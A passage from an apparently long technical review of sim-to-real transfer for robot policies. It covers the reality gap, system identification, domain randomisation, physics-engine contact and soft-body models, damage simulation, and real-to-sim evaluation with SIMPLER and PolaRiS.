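Trials run on the same day can share errors, just as trials in the same scene can. If someone knocks a camera on Tuesday morning, the error affects all of that day's trials, and running 50 more before evening does not average it out. The dependence is stronger when nobody resets the scene between trials. In the simulated factory of *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), each job starts from the state the previous jobs left, so one misplaced part can spoil several later jobs. The paper therefore recommends treating a whole run as one observation or modelling the dependence between jobs explicitly.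 Sequential tests need the same correction, because a string of related failures can otherwise look like strong evidence and stop the experiment too soon.

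## Why do policies that work in simulation fail on real robots?

A simulator can run hundreds of trials cheaply, but a policy that reliably puts a cup in a rack in simulation may still drop a real cup.

No simulator copies the world exactly. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, separate the simulator's errors from their effect on a given policy π:

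performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J is the policy's average score. The gap can be close to zero even in a crude simulator if the policy is robust to the simulator's errors. The gap therefore depends on both the policy and the simulator, so it may be small for one policy and large for another in the same simulator.

### Small errors that spoil a rollout

Simulated cameras leave out many faults of real ones, such as lens flare and the missing pixels that depth cameras produce on shiny surfaces. If part of a steel cup's rim is missing from the depth image, the gripper may close too low and knock the cup over. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*LadderMan*, 2026) trained a humanoid robot in simulation to climb ladders using depth images. Real ladders have side rails and supports in many shapes, so the researchers sometimes hid everything except the rungs during training. The resulting policy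 completed 22 of 30 real climbs, while a version trained without this step completed none of 30.

Simulated motors often deliver any requested torque instantly. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that a small four-legged robot called Minitaur often sank to the ground under a controller that worked in simulation. In their motor model, torque rose in proportion to current, but in a real motor it levels off. A robot arm whose simulation had the same fault might carry a heavy mug slightly too low and hit the edge of the rack.

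Delays make a policy react to a situation that has already changed. On Minitaur, 15 to 19 milliseconds passed between a command from the learned controller and a sensor reading that showed its effect, but the standard simulator had no delay. A gripper moving at 50 centimetres per second travels nearly a centimetre in that time. The policy corrects too late, overshoots and corrects again, so a motion that was stable in simulation can become a growing wobble.

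The simulator also needs each object's mass and friction, which developers rarely know. A policy that learns to grip an empty cup just firmly enough will let a full one slip. Even with the right values, most physics engines simplify contact by treating objects as rigid and the places where they touch as points. A simulated cup may therefore stay fixed between the fingers when a real one would swing round and catch on the rack.

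In a closed loop, each of these small errors can lead to larger ones. *Physical AI* describes two other problems that better physics would not solve. The robot may meet objects that its training did not cover, and the simulator's rule for success may be wrong. For example, the rule may accept a part that has been pushed to the right depth but would fall out of a real fixture.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

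System identification, a method from control engineering, means adjusting a simulator's parameters until it reproduces measurements from the real machine. Tan and colleagues dismantled a four-legged Minitaur robot, measured and weighed its parts, and tested the friction in its motors. To measure the delay, they sent a motor a brief pulse and timed how long the sensors took to report the movement. They also replaced the motor model with one in which torque levels off as current rises. Before these changes, the real robot fell immediately when it ran a policy from the simulator. Afterwards it galloped at 1.18 metres per second, compared with 1.34 in simulation.

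Tuning a simulator's parameters cannot add a mechanism that its equations leave out. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) spent more than a week tuning a conventional model of the spring-loaded joints in ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A policy trained with that model could not take a single step on the real robot without falling.

They then trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque from its current speed and position error and the values 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. The training data took less than four minutes to record. On held-out recordings, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, against 3.55 for an ideal motor model. The error rose to 0.97 on movements produced by the trained policies, which differed from those in the recordings. With this network in the simulator, a new policy ran at 1.5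 metres per second on the real robot and 1.58 in simulation. According to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), Tan's hand-written motor model was used in one of the earliest successful transfers for four-legged robots, and Hwangbo's learned model came later.

### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings during training, so that the policy has to work under all of them. Nick Jakobi proposed an early version in 1997, which hid badly modelled details in an "envelope of noise". Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained an object detector on simulated scenes with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres.

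In the same year, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, did this for physics. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E over μ ~ ρ [ E over τ ~ p(τ | π, μ) [ Σ r(s_t, a_t) ] ]

Here μ is a set of simulator parameters, such as masses and friction, and ρ is the distribution the developer draws them from. τ is a rollout under those parameters, and r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t. The computer draws a new μ for each rollout, and training raises the average reward over all rollouts.

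Peng and colleagues randomised 95 simulation parameters while training an arm to push a puck to a target. The policy succeeded in 89% of 28 real trials. A policy trained without randomisation failed in all ten of its trials, but it also had no memory of earlier steps. Memory lets a policy infer how the puck slides. A policy with randomisation but no memory succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, so randomisation probably accounts for most of the improvement. The first policy's real-world success rate fell to 29% when they stopped varying the time between actions in training, and to 25% when they left out sensor noise instead. Each of these two figures comes from fewer than 20 trials.

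A policy trained with randomisation tends to move cautiously because it must cope with every surface. In Tan's simulated tests, randomised training gave lower average scores that varied less between conditions. Randomisation also depends on a reasonably accurate simulator. Random pushes during training did not make Minitaur policies work on the real robot when the simulator lacked the better motor model and the delay.

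### Why walking transferred before handling objects

Legged robots now perform difficult movements learned in simulation. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports cartwheels, sprints and jumping spins on a real humanoid. It randomised only ground friction, joint calibration and the torso's centre of mass, and added random disturbances. In *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one policy performed several extreme motions on real robots.

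Some of the evidence for these successes is qualitative. *AGILE* (2026) reports that five humanoid tasks transferred to hardware, but its authors had no motion-capture system and measured tracking in a second simulator.

In *LadderMan*, the policy completed 9, 6 and 7 out of 10 climbs on three real ladders. In simulation, it succeeded more than 95% of the time on ladders with slopes of 55 to 65 degrees and rungs 24 to 28 centimetres apart. The real ladder with 7 successes falls within those ranges, and a policy with a true success rate of 95% would complete 7 or fewer of 10 climbs only about 1% of the time. Part of the difference may come from that ladder's rungs, which measure 20 centimetres across, compared with 8 on the other two.

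Walking is easier to transfer than manipulation, partly because the simulator mainly has to describe the robot, which stays much the same from one run to the next. Developers can measure its limbs and motors once, and its feet mostly touch firm ground. *VIRAL* (2025) argues that varying a few quantities in simulation, such as terrain and mass, is enough for walking, and that engineers can model leg motors fairly well. Robot hands have friction, loose gears and overheating motors that simulators often omit, and the objects they handle change from task to task. Walking also leaves more room for correction, because a robot whose foot slips a centimetre can adjust on the next step, whereas a robot inserting a peg misses the hole if it is a centimetre off.

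Touch adds another difficulty. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) attributes the slow progress with robot hands to limited touch sensors and poor motor models. *ConCent* (2026) reports that system identification and domain randomisation often fail for tasks such as insertion. According to *TDC* (2026), system identification can fail because simplified contact models cannot fully reproduce real contact, even with well-fitted parameters.

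LadderMan's robot also did manual work at the top of the ladder, such as replacing a light bulb, but a person controlled its arms remotely. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), a policy trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones averaged 35% success on a real arm in ten trials per task.

### Why the training simulator is a biased test

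A policy usually scores higher in the simulator it was trained in than on a real robot. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) optimised a four-legged robot's gait in simulation for distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 millimetres on the real robot.

Two numbers defined each gait, so the researchers could map the possible gaits with 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. Many gaits worked well in both, but some that did very well in simulation did badly on the robot. An optimiser that uses only the simulated score will not rule these gaits out, and it will exploit unrealistic slipping or bouncing if that makes the simulated robot go further.

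Random simulator errors are enough to make the best simulated gait look better than it is. Suppose ten gaits would all cover 400 millimetres in reality, and the simulator's error for each gait is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 millimetres. The best simulated gait will appear to cover about 550 millimetres on average. Reporting the luckiest of ten checkpoints creates a similar bias, which more rollouts can reduce. More rollouts do not help here because the simulator repeats the same error for a given gait every time.

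Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias:

bias = E[max over θ of Ĵ_n(θ)] − max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and ξ for one set of simulator parameters. J(θ, ξ) is the policy's expected score under that set, and Ĵ_n is its average over the n sets used in training. The first term is the best score the optimiser finds on those sets, and the second is the best possible average over all sets. Training on more sets reduces the bias on average. But the formula assumes that the real world resembles one of the possible sets, so it does not cover a mechanism that all of them lack.

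*SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five systems for low-cost arms on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on the real robot. Four were policies fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations, and the fifth combined one of those policies with a language model. All five scored higher in simulation, but they ranked in the same order in both settings, so the simulator was still useful for choosing between them.

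A policy can come to exploit a simulator's errors if developers fine-tune it in simulation or choose checkpoints by their simulated scores. A policy trained only on real recordings has had no chance to do this. Some fine-tuning in simulation can still make the test more informative, since a policy may otherwise fail just because the simulated images look unfamiliar. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning raised the average rank correlation between simulated and real results for five policies from 0.70 to 0.875, but warns that too much fine-tuning ties a policy to fixed movements and hides how well it generalises.

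An independent test simulator would need a different physics engine from the one used in training, with its own contact model. Testing in a second engine, as in AGILE, is a useful start, but agreement between the two engines can't reveal a wrong arm mass if both load it from the same robot description. The test simulator's parameters should therefore come from separate measurements. Developers should not train policies in the test simulator or repeatedly use it to select checkpoints, and they should check its scores and success rules against some real trials.

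Those real trials should also cover safety. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a policy can succeed at its task on a real robot while still relying on a false assumption about safety. For example, a grip that is harmless in simulation might crack the real cup before the robot places it in the rack.

### More simulation or more real data?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that imitating human demonstrations will not make robots reliable enough, and that people cannot keep correcting a policy by hand for every new task. He proposes building simulated copies of real settings where policies learn by trial and error, and he expects this approach to replace the other two.

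Some results from 2026 support heavier use of simulation. *MolmoB0T* (2026) compared policies trained in simulation with policies trained on a large collection of real demonstrations, testing each in 120 real pick-and-place trials. In one pair with identical network designs, the simulation-trained policy did significantly better. *SimVLA* (2026) reports that a simulation-trained policy for a mobile robot made more progress on its tasks than π0.5 fine-tuned on 50 real demonstrations.

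*Zero-HLM* (2026) compares humanoid robot policies trained on simulated and real demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations per task, policies trained on simulated data succeeded in 43.3% of real-world trials, and those trained on real data succeeded in 46.7%. With 800 simulated demonstrations, success rose to 66.7%. When the researchers changed the robot's starting position, the table or the objects, a policy trained on 800 varied simulated demonstrations succeeded in 69% of trials, compared with 23% for a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations. Individual simulated demonstrations were no better than real ones, but there were more of them and they covered more situations.

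*VIRAL* argues that simulation alone is unlikely to produce general-purpose robots that walk and handle objects in the near future, because contact and everyday objects vary too much. It recommends combining simulation with learning from real demonstrations. Aljalbout and colleagues see untapped potential in simulation but are unsure whether it will remain a major tool.

The disagreement depends largely on why policies fail. If a policy fails because it has seen too few kitchens and cups, a simulator can easily supply more, and the pick-and-place results suggest this works. If it fails because the simulated peg slides where a real one jams, more simulated data repeats the error. For such tasks, *ConCent* fits the simulated contact to one real demonstration, then keeps the policy close to that contact while it trains in simulation.

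## How well do physics engines simulate contact, soft objects and damage?

A simulator's physics engine computes forces and motion, which determine whether a simulated peg slides into its hole or jams. Most engines for robotics treat objects as rigid. This works fairly well for a mug on a counter but badly for a towel, and it means the mug can't break.

### One step of a rigid-body simulation

A physics engine advances the scene in steps of a few milliseconds. It begins each step with collision detection, finding pairs of objects that touch or nearly touch. For each pair, it computes the gap φ between the surfaces, which is negative if they overlap, and the direction in which the objects would push each other apart.

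The engine then solves for the contact forces. Rigid objects cannot pass through each other, and they can push but not pull. They also push only where they touch. If f_n is the force pushing the surfaces apart, these conditions are

φ ≥ 0, f_n ≥ 0, φ × f_n = 0

The last condition, called complementarity, means that the gap or the force must be zero. Friction f_t acts along the surface, and Coulomb's law limits it:

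|f_t| ≤ μ × f_n

Here μ is the coefficient of friction. The surfaces stick as long as the friction needed to hold them is below this limit. Once they slide, friction equals the limit and opposes the sliding. Finally, the engine adds up the forces on each object, updates its velocity and moves it.

Solving for the forces is the slow part, because each contact affects the others. Pressing on the top plate of a stack changes the force at every plate below. Engines therefore approximate the conditions, and they do so differently, as Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, explain. Drake lets objects overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a damped spring:

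f_n = k × (1 + b × δ̇) × δ

δ is the depth of the overlap, δ̇ is how fast it grows, and k and b set the stiffness and damping. The force is zero when the objects don't overlap, and it never pulls. With a stiffness of 10,800 newtons per metre, a 300-gram mug resting on one such contact would sink about a quarter of a millimetre into the counter.

According to MuJoCo's documentation, the engine drops strict complementarity. This makes the problem convex, so each step has a single solution that a computer can find quickly. Contacts behave like damped springs, and friction is softened too. Objects can glide slightly above a surface, or creep under a steady load that real friction would resist.

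Bullet treats contact as rigid and refines the forces one contact at a time, but it can stop after a fixed number of rounds with some errors remaining. PhysX, the engine in several NVIDIA simulators, also treats contact as rigid. It separates overlapping objects within a single step, up to a maximum speed that the developer can set, according to *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

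### A grasp that holds or slips

Suppose a gripper holds a 300-gram mug between two fingers, each pressing with 5 newtons. The mug weighs 2.94 newtons, and friction can support up to 2 × μ × 5 newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.30, the limit is 3.0 newtons and the mug doesn't slip. If μ is 0.28, the limit is 2.8 newtons, and the unsupported 0.14 newtons accelerate the mug downwards at about 0.5 metres per second squared. After half a second it has slid 6 centimetres, probably out of the gripper.

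A change of 0.02 in μ therefore turns a success into a failure. Even at μ = 0.30, the grasp holds only if the arm accelerates upwards at less than 0.2 metres per second squared. Testing at a single value of μ gives a misleadingly definite answer, and a tester would learn more by repeating the rollout over the plausible range.

The way an engine approximates friction can matter more than this. The documentation of Genesis, another engine, describes replacing the circular limit on friction with a four-sided pyramid inside it to simplify computation. The pyramid allows full friction towards its four corners, but 29% less midway between them. If gravity pulled in one of these midway directions, a mug with a nominal μ of 0.30 would behave as if μ were 0.21 and fall.

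### Simulated and real impacts

Acosta and colleagues measured the engines' errors against 550 recordings of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube tossed onto a wooden table. They tuned friction, stiffness and damping in each engine to match the recordings, then started the simulated cube with the same position and velocity as the real one. The errors below are averages over the cube's path.

| Engine | Position error | Rotation error | Best-fitting μ |
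|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |

These are good results for a tumbling cube. An error of a centimetre and a half could still put a cup on the wrong side of a peg in a dish rack, though the error has less chance to grow if the robot lowers the cup slowly. The rotation errors varied widely from toss to toss. Drake and Bullet produced too little bounce, so the simulated cube occasionally slid where the real one bounced and came to rest on a different face. All three engines did badly on some tosses, often when an edge or corner scraped the table.

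The friction values are more worrying for grasping, because a value that reproduces tosses well may be wrong for a grasp. A tilt test on the real cube and table gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but the values that best fit the tosses ranged from 0.10 in Drake to 0.36 in Bullet, probably because the fit compensates for other approximations in each engine. If two fingers gripped this cube with the same friction as the table, each would have to press with 10 newtons at the measured value, 18 at Drake's and 5 at Bullet's.

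Acosta and colleagues also simulated 22 landings of Cassie, a two-legged robot, in Drake and MuJoCo. Both engines closely reproduced the vertical speed of its pelvis in the 50 milliseconds around impact. But when the robot landed on the backs of its feet, the simulated body twisted more than the real one. A real foot presses on an area, while the engines applied force at single points, which cannot resist twisting.

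A rigid model also predicts a single outcome for each impact. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a more recent comparison with a real robot, notes that impacts cause vibrations and that surfaces meant to make contact at the same time may do so at slightly different moments. The motion just after contact therefore varies unpredictably between repetitions.

Newton, a newer open-source engine from NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research, offers an alternative to point contacts. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* describes an option, modelled on one in Drake, that spreads pressure over the whole contact area so the contact can resist twisting. Newton can also detect collisions on detailed shapes from design files, which helps with tight fits such as electrical connectors. It simulates most rigid objects with a version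 of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and uses separate solvers for soft ones. NVIDIA reports that this version is 475 times faster on manipulation tasks than an earlier GPU version of MuJoCo, but that figure doesn't measure how closely the simulated contacts match real ones.

### False contacts

Physics engines sometimes compute a contact where there is none. In one run on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond simulation step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

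Zhou and colleagues traced such failures to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection. The small pieces that make up a thin basket wall can fall below this threshold, and PhysX then computes a deep overlap between objects that are not touching. The median false overlap between the can and the basket was 21.5 millimetres. Separating them by that distance in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

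The researchers then placed the can in the basket without a robot, in 300 positions. PhysX threw it out in 91% of them, and making the can ten times heavier barely changed that rate. MuJoCo threw it out in only 5%, because it separates overlapping objects gradually, over about 39 milliseconds. Limiting PhysX's separation speed to 0.1 metres per second stopped the ejections in this test. But even a looser limit affected some tasks when it was applied throughout a rollout, and LingBot-VA's success rate on one of them fell from 90% to 50%.

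Correcting the threshold worked better. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new rollouts, up from 89 before the correction. Its score on 39 other tasks hardly changed. The error had also helped some rollouts succeed, because cans ejected from the basket may fall back in. Of 19 successful rollouts with a false contact, 10 failed when the researchers replayed the same actions with the ejection slowed.

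The problem is much rarer on the two MuJoCo benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues checked, LIBERO and the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa, where 7 of 700 rollouts contained it. In RoboLab, which uses PhysX, they found a different error, in which objects passed through the gripper or stuck to it after it had opened. A false contact lasts one physics step and falls between two video frames, so testers cannot identify it from video alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend recording every physics step.

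### Cloth, rope, food and liquid

Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid mug. A towel needs thousands, because each part can move separately.

The simplest approach is a mass-spring model, which represents the towel as small masses joined by springs. Each spring pulls or pushes in proportion to how far it is from its resting length L:

force = k × (distance between the masses − L)

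A mass-spring model takes little computation per step, but stiff springs need short steps. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, a simple simulation becomes unstable if the step exceeds 2√(m/k). With 1-gram masses and springs of 1,000 newtons per metre, the limit is 2 milliseconds. Springs a hundred times stiffer reduce it to 0.2 milliseconds, so each second of motion takes ten times as many steps. The right stiffness depends on the number of springs and how they connect, so developers have to fit it to the object's observed behaviour.

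The finite-element method divides an object into small volumes, often tetrahedra, and computes the stress in each from how much it has deformed. It uses properties that laboratories can measure, such as a rubber's stiffness, and suits solid food such as carrots. It takes more computation because most versions solve a large system of equations linking all the elements' corners at each time step. Halving the width of the elements multiplies their number by eight. Simulating a cut through a carrot takes even more computation, since the engine has to create new surfaces and divide the elements again.

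Particle methods suit materials that flow. Smoothed-particle hydrodynamics represents a liquid as particles that push apart when they crowd together, so most of the computation goes into finding each particle's neighbours. The material point method represents a material such as sand or dough as particles but computes the forces on a grid, so it also has to update the grid.

*Alloy* (Gupta and Rohilla, 2026) combines several of these methods in an engine built on Newton. One example represents 98 millilitres of water with 1,536 particles. Each particle holds 0.064 millilitres, roughly one drop, so the simulation cannot represent a smaller splash. Halving the particles' width would require over 12,000 particles.

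When a simulated robot wipes a counter with a towel, the towel's solver and the arm's solver must exchange forces. Alloy places stand-ins for the robot's parts in the towel's simulation, then applies the forces on those stand-ins to the simulated robot. Stiff contact between light objects needs frequent exchanges, for the same reason that stiff springs need short time steps.

Simulations of soft materials also speed up less when many scenes run at once. Increasing the number of copies of a scene on a single GPU from one to 64 raised Alloy's total output 39-fold for a robot arm, 20-fold for a cotton sheet and 13-fold for a 200-millilitre pour. Gupta and Rohilla checked the engine against ten textbook formulas, including the sag of a hanging cable and the force of still water on a wall. All ten errors were within tolerances set beforehand. Checks like these show that a program solves its equations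 correctly, but a simulated towel with the wrong stiffness would still fold differently from the real one.

### A plush toy, a rope and a T-shaped block

*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a simulator with soft objects can predict a policy's real-world success. The robot had to pack a plush sloth into a box, thread a rope through a clip, and push a rigid T-shaped block to a target position. The researchers modelled each object with masses and springs, and adjusted individual springs until the simulated object moved like the real one in a video of a person handling it. They rendered images with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scanned scene as many small coloured blobs, and matched the colours to the robot's cameras.

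The researchers trained four types of policy on real demonstrations only. They then ran each saved checkpoint from the same 16 to 27 starting arrangements in simulation and in reality. The table gives the Pearson correlation r between the simulated and real success rates. An r of 1 means that the rates, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

| Simulator | Plush toy | Rope | T-block |
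|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without the detailed physics fit | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| Without colour matching | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Isaac Lab (NVIDIA) | not feasible | 0.237 | 0.649 |

Without the detailed fit, all the springs in an object had the same stiffness, and the sloth's limbs did not go into the box. Accurate physics mattered most for this task. For the rigid block, the researchers changed the friction, and the correlation barely changed, perhaps because a policy with visual feedback can correct its pushes. For both the rope and the block, wrong colours did more harm than the less accurate physics.

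Zhang and colleagues also report the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they find the largest gap in real performance between it and any other policy where the simulator puts the two in the wrong order, then average these gaps over all policies. A perfect ranking would score 0. The result was 0.076 for the toy, 0.174 for the rope and 0.108 for the block. Because each checkpoint had so few rollouts, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

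The simulator runs at 5 to 30 frames per second on one GPU. Testing was still several times faster than on the real robot, because the researchers used several GPUs and nobody had to reset the scene. Each new toy needs its own scan and handling video. The comparison covers only whether the robot completed the task, not whether the simulated gripper squeezed the sloth as hard as the real one did. With a fragile object, that force decides the outcome.

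### Damage as a threshold

A glass simulated as a rigid body does not break, however many times it falls onto a tiled floor. To simulate a break, the engine would have to compute the stress inside the glass, decide where a crack starts, and replace the glass with fragments in the middle of a rollout. Specialised programs can do this, but Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) point out in *OOPSIEVERSE* that these programs need detailed material properties that robotics simulators do not have. The programs are also unnecessary for a benchmark that checks only whether the glass reached the shelf.

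Balaji and colleagues instead developed DamageSim, an add-on that gives each part of an object a health score, starting at 100. It divides the contact forces on the part into F₁, along the direction in which the part is accelerating, and F₂, the rest. A knock mostly produces F₁, and a steady squeeze F₂. In each physics step,

load = α × F₁ + β × F₂

health lost = λ × max(load − E, 0)

The user sets α and β, the threshold E, and the rate λ at which damage builds up above E. Under similar rules for heat and liquid, an object loses health for every degree outside its safe temperature range and for every liquid particle touching it beyond a permitted number. The heat rule has limited detail because the simulator stores only one temperature per object, so a pan's handle is as hot as its base.

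Whether an impact exceeds a force threshold for breakage depends on how the engine simulates contact. If a 300-gram mug hits a counter at 1 metre per second and stops in 2 milliseconds, the average force is 150 newtons. If softer simulated contact stretches the stop to 20 milliseconds, the force is 15 newtons. With a threshold of 50 newtons, the mug would break only in the engine with the stiffer contact. In their cube tosses, Acosta and colleagues found that MuJoCo produced longer contacts with lower peak forces than Drake or Bullet.

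Knocks below the damage threshold never add up, so the model leaves out wear. Lost health doesn't change the simulated physics. A mug with no health left still holds coffee, and a spill does not make the floor slippery.

Even an approximate damage score reveals behaviour that a success rate misses. GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of rollouts, but did so without damage in only 4%. The score can also help in training. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on all demonstrations recorded without damage feedback, and another on a larger set with the damaging ones removed. They ran each policy 20 times on a real arm, shelving a cereal box or pouring water. Unsafe behaviour, such as toppling a fragile object or wetting a laptop, occurred in 75% of trials with the first policy and 15% with the second. This is evidence that the score helps distinguish safer behaviour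 from less safe behaviour, but not that it predicts how often real objects would break.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) presents AA-Robotics-Sim, a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, with a bonus task called the fragile dishwasher. In the ordinary dishwasher task, a dish counts as loaded if it rests in the rack and the robot's hands are clear of it, so a dish that lands roughly can still count. Only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 rollouts. At that level of skill, a count of broken dishes would mostly measure how often models drop or knock them on the way to the rack.

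To simulate a breaking dish realistically, a physics engine would need the dish's stiffness, wall thickness and resistance to cracking, and the correct contact area and duration. It would also need the size of any scratches, because cracks in ceramic and glass usually start at existing flaws. Simulating burning would require data on how quickly each material heats up and the temperature at which it melts or ignites. Simulating wear would require data on how many repetitions of a given load a part can withstand.

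Alloy comes with 90 files of measured material properties, such as density, stiffness and friction. Breaking loads are harder to measure, because each test destroys an object and two plates from the same box can break at different loads. Breaking ten plates would give a fair estimate of the average breaking load, but a poor estimate for the weakest plate in a hundred, which a robot is most likely to break.

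## How can a real scene be rebuilt in simulation to test a policy?

A policy chooses its movements from camera images, so a useful test needs realistic images as well as accurate contact forces. A policy trained on real images may miss a simulated cup just because the counter is the wrong colour. Real-to-sim evaluation therefore copies both the shapes and the appearance of a real scene, then runs policies trained on real data in the copy.

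### SIMPLER's pasted photographs

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, showed that policies for robot arms can be tested in simulated versions of real scenes. In their system, SIMPLER, a simulated scene only has to be realistic enough that policies which do better in it also do better in reality.

The simulated arm has to respond to commands as the real one does. Li and colleagues took commands from existing recordings of the real robot, replayed them in the simulator and compared the paths of the two grippers. They then searched for the joint stiffness and damping that gave the smallest

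error = average distance between the grippers + average difference in their orientation

With the real controller's settings, the simulated gripper missed a Coke can that the real one had picked up, but it succeeded with the fitted settings. Less accurate settings also made the simulator worse at ranking policies.

For the images, the researchers used a version of green-screening. They took one frame from the real camera and erased the robot and the movable objects with an image-editing tool. The simulator drew only the robot and the objects, and software pasted these over the edited frame. They also copied real textures onto the simulated objects and adjusted the colours of the robot's arm.

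The simulated arm's colours mattered a good deal. The policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the original simulated arm, but succeeded in 29.3% of rollouts with one recoloured version. To test whether the policy was equally sensitive in the real world, the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper. This hurt Octo-Base's performance more than that of another policy, RT-1-X. Octo-Base had also been the more sensitive of the two in simulation.

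Li and colleagues tested SIMPLER with more than 1,500 paired trials, in simulation and in reality, using two robots and eight families of tasks. SIMPLER's background is a pasted photograph, which shows the scene from one fixed position. A camera on the robot's wrist moves with the gripper, so the counter should grow and shift in the image as the gripper comes down towards a cup, and a flat photograph can't reproduce this. Jain and colleagues point out that most current generalist policies use a wrist camera, which rules out testing them in SIMPLER.

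### Two measures of agreement

To judge a simulator, researchers need several policies with both real and simulated scores. Let R_i be the real score of policy i and S_i its simulated score, with averages R̄ and S̄. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √[Σ (R_i − R̄)² × Σ (S_i − S̄)²]

It ranges from 1, for a rising straight line, to −1, for a falling one, and is near 0 if the scores have no linear relationship.

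Li and colleagues argue that r can mislead when used alone. A simulator that ranks every policy correctly gets a lower r if the scores follow a curve. If all the policies are about equally good, small chance differences between them can change r drastically. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which depends only on pairs of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order:

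V(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator has policies i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0

MMRV = (1/N) × Σ over i of [the largest V(i, j) over all j]

N is the number of policies. Suppose three policies have these scores:

| Policy | Real score | Simulated score | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The simulator ranks B above C, although C's real score is 0.1 higher. The MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.07, and r is 0.88. Suppose instead that the simulated scores for A, B and C were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7. The simulator would again misorder one pair, A and B, but their real scores differ by 0.3. The MMRV would rise to 0.2 and r would fall to about −0.04. Neither measure requires simulated scores to equal real ones, so a simulator can do well on both and still get every success rate wrong.

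On the tasks for one of its two robots, SIMPLER reached an average r of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056 across six policies. Prediction error on recorded demonstrations did much worse, with an r of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. In a test with three policies opening and closing drawers, matching only part of the image gave worse results than matching none of it. The MMRV was 0.087 without any matching, 0.142 when the researchers matched the background and the drawer but not the robot, and 0.050 when they matched all three. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies between parts of an image confuse a policy, though three policies are too few to establish this.

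### From a video to a test scene

PolaRiS, a system by Jain and colleagues, replaces the flat photograph with a three-dimensional model of the room. Software can render this model from any position, including the robot's moving wrist.

A user first films the scene from many positions for two to five minutes, with a printed board of known size in view. Software works out where the camera was in each frame, and the board provides the true scale and orientation. The user films the robot in a separate video.

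The system then represents the room's appearance as a large number of small coloured discs, called Gaussian splats because each fades from its centre outwards along a bell curve. Each disc has a position, an orientation, a size, a colour and an opacity. To draw a pixel, the software follows the line of sight through the discs from front to back and blends their colours:

pixel colour = Σ c_i × α_i × (1 − α_1) × … × (1 − α_(i−1))

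Here c_i is the colour of the i-th disc on the line and α_i is its opacity at that point. If the nearest disc has an opacity of 0.6 and the next one 0.5, they contribute 60% and 20% of the colour, and whatever lies behind them contributes the remaining 20%. An optimiser adjusts the discs until the rendered views match the frames of the video.

Splats have no solid surface, so a simulated cup would fall through a counter made of them. PolaRiS therefore computes the distance to the surfaces from many viewpoints and merges the results into a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. The simulator, NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, uses the mesh to compute contact, while the splats supply the camera images. If the mesh and the splats differ by a centimetre, the gripper will hit the counter a centimetre before or after it appears to.

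The scanned robot also has to move. PolaRiS attaches each of the robot's discs to one rigid part of the arm, and when the joints turn, a disc at position μ moves to

μ′ = R(q) × μ + t(q)

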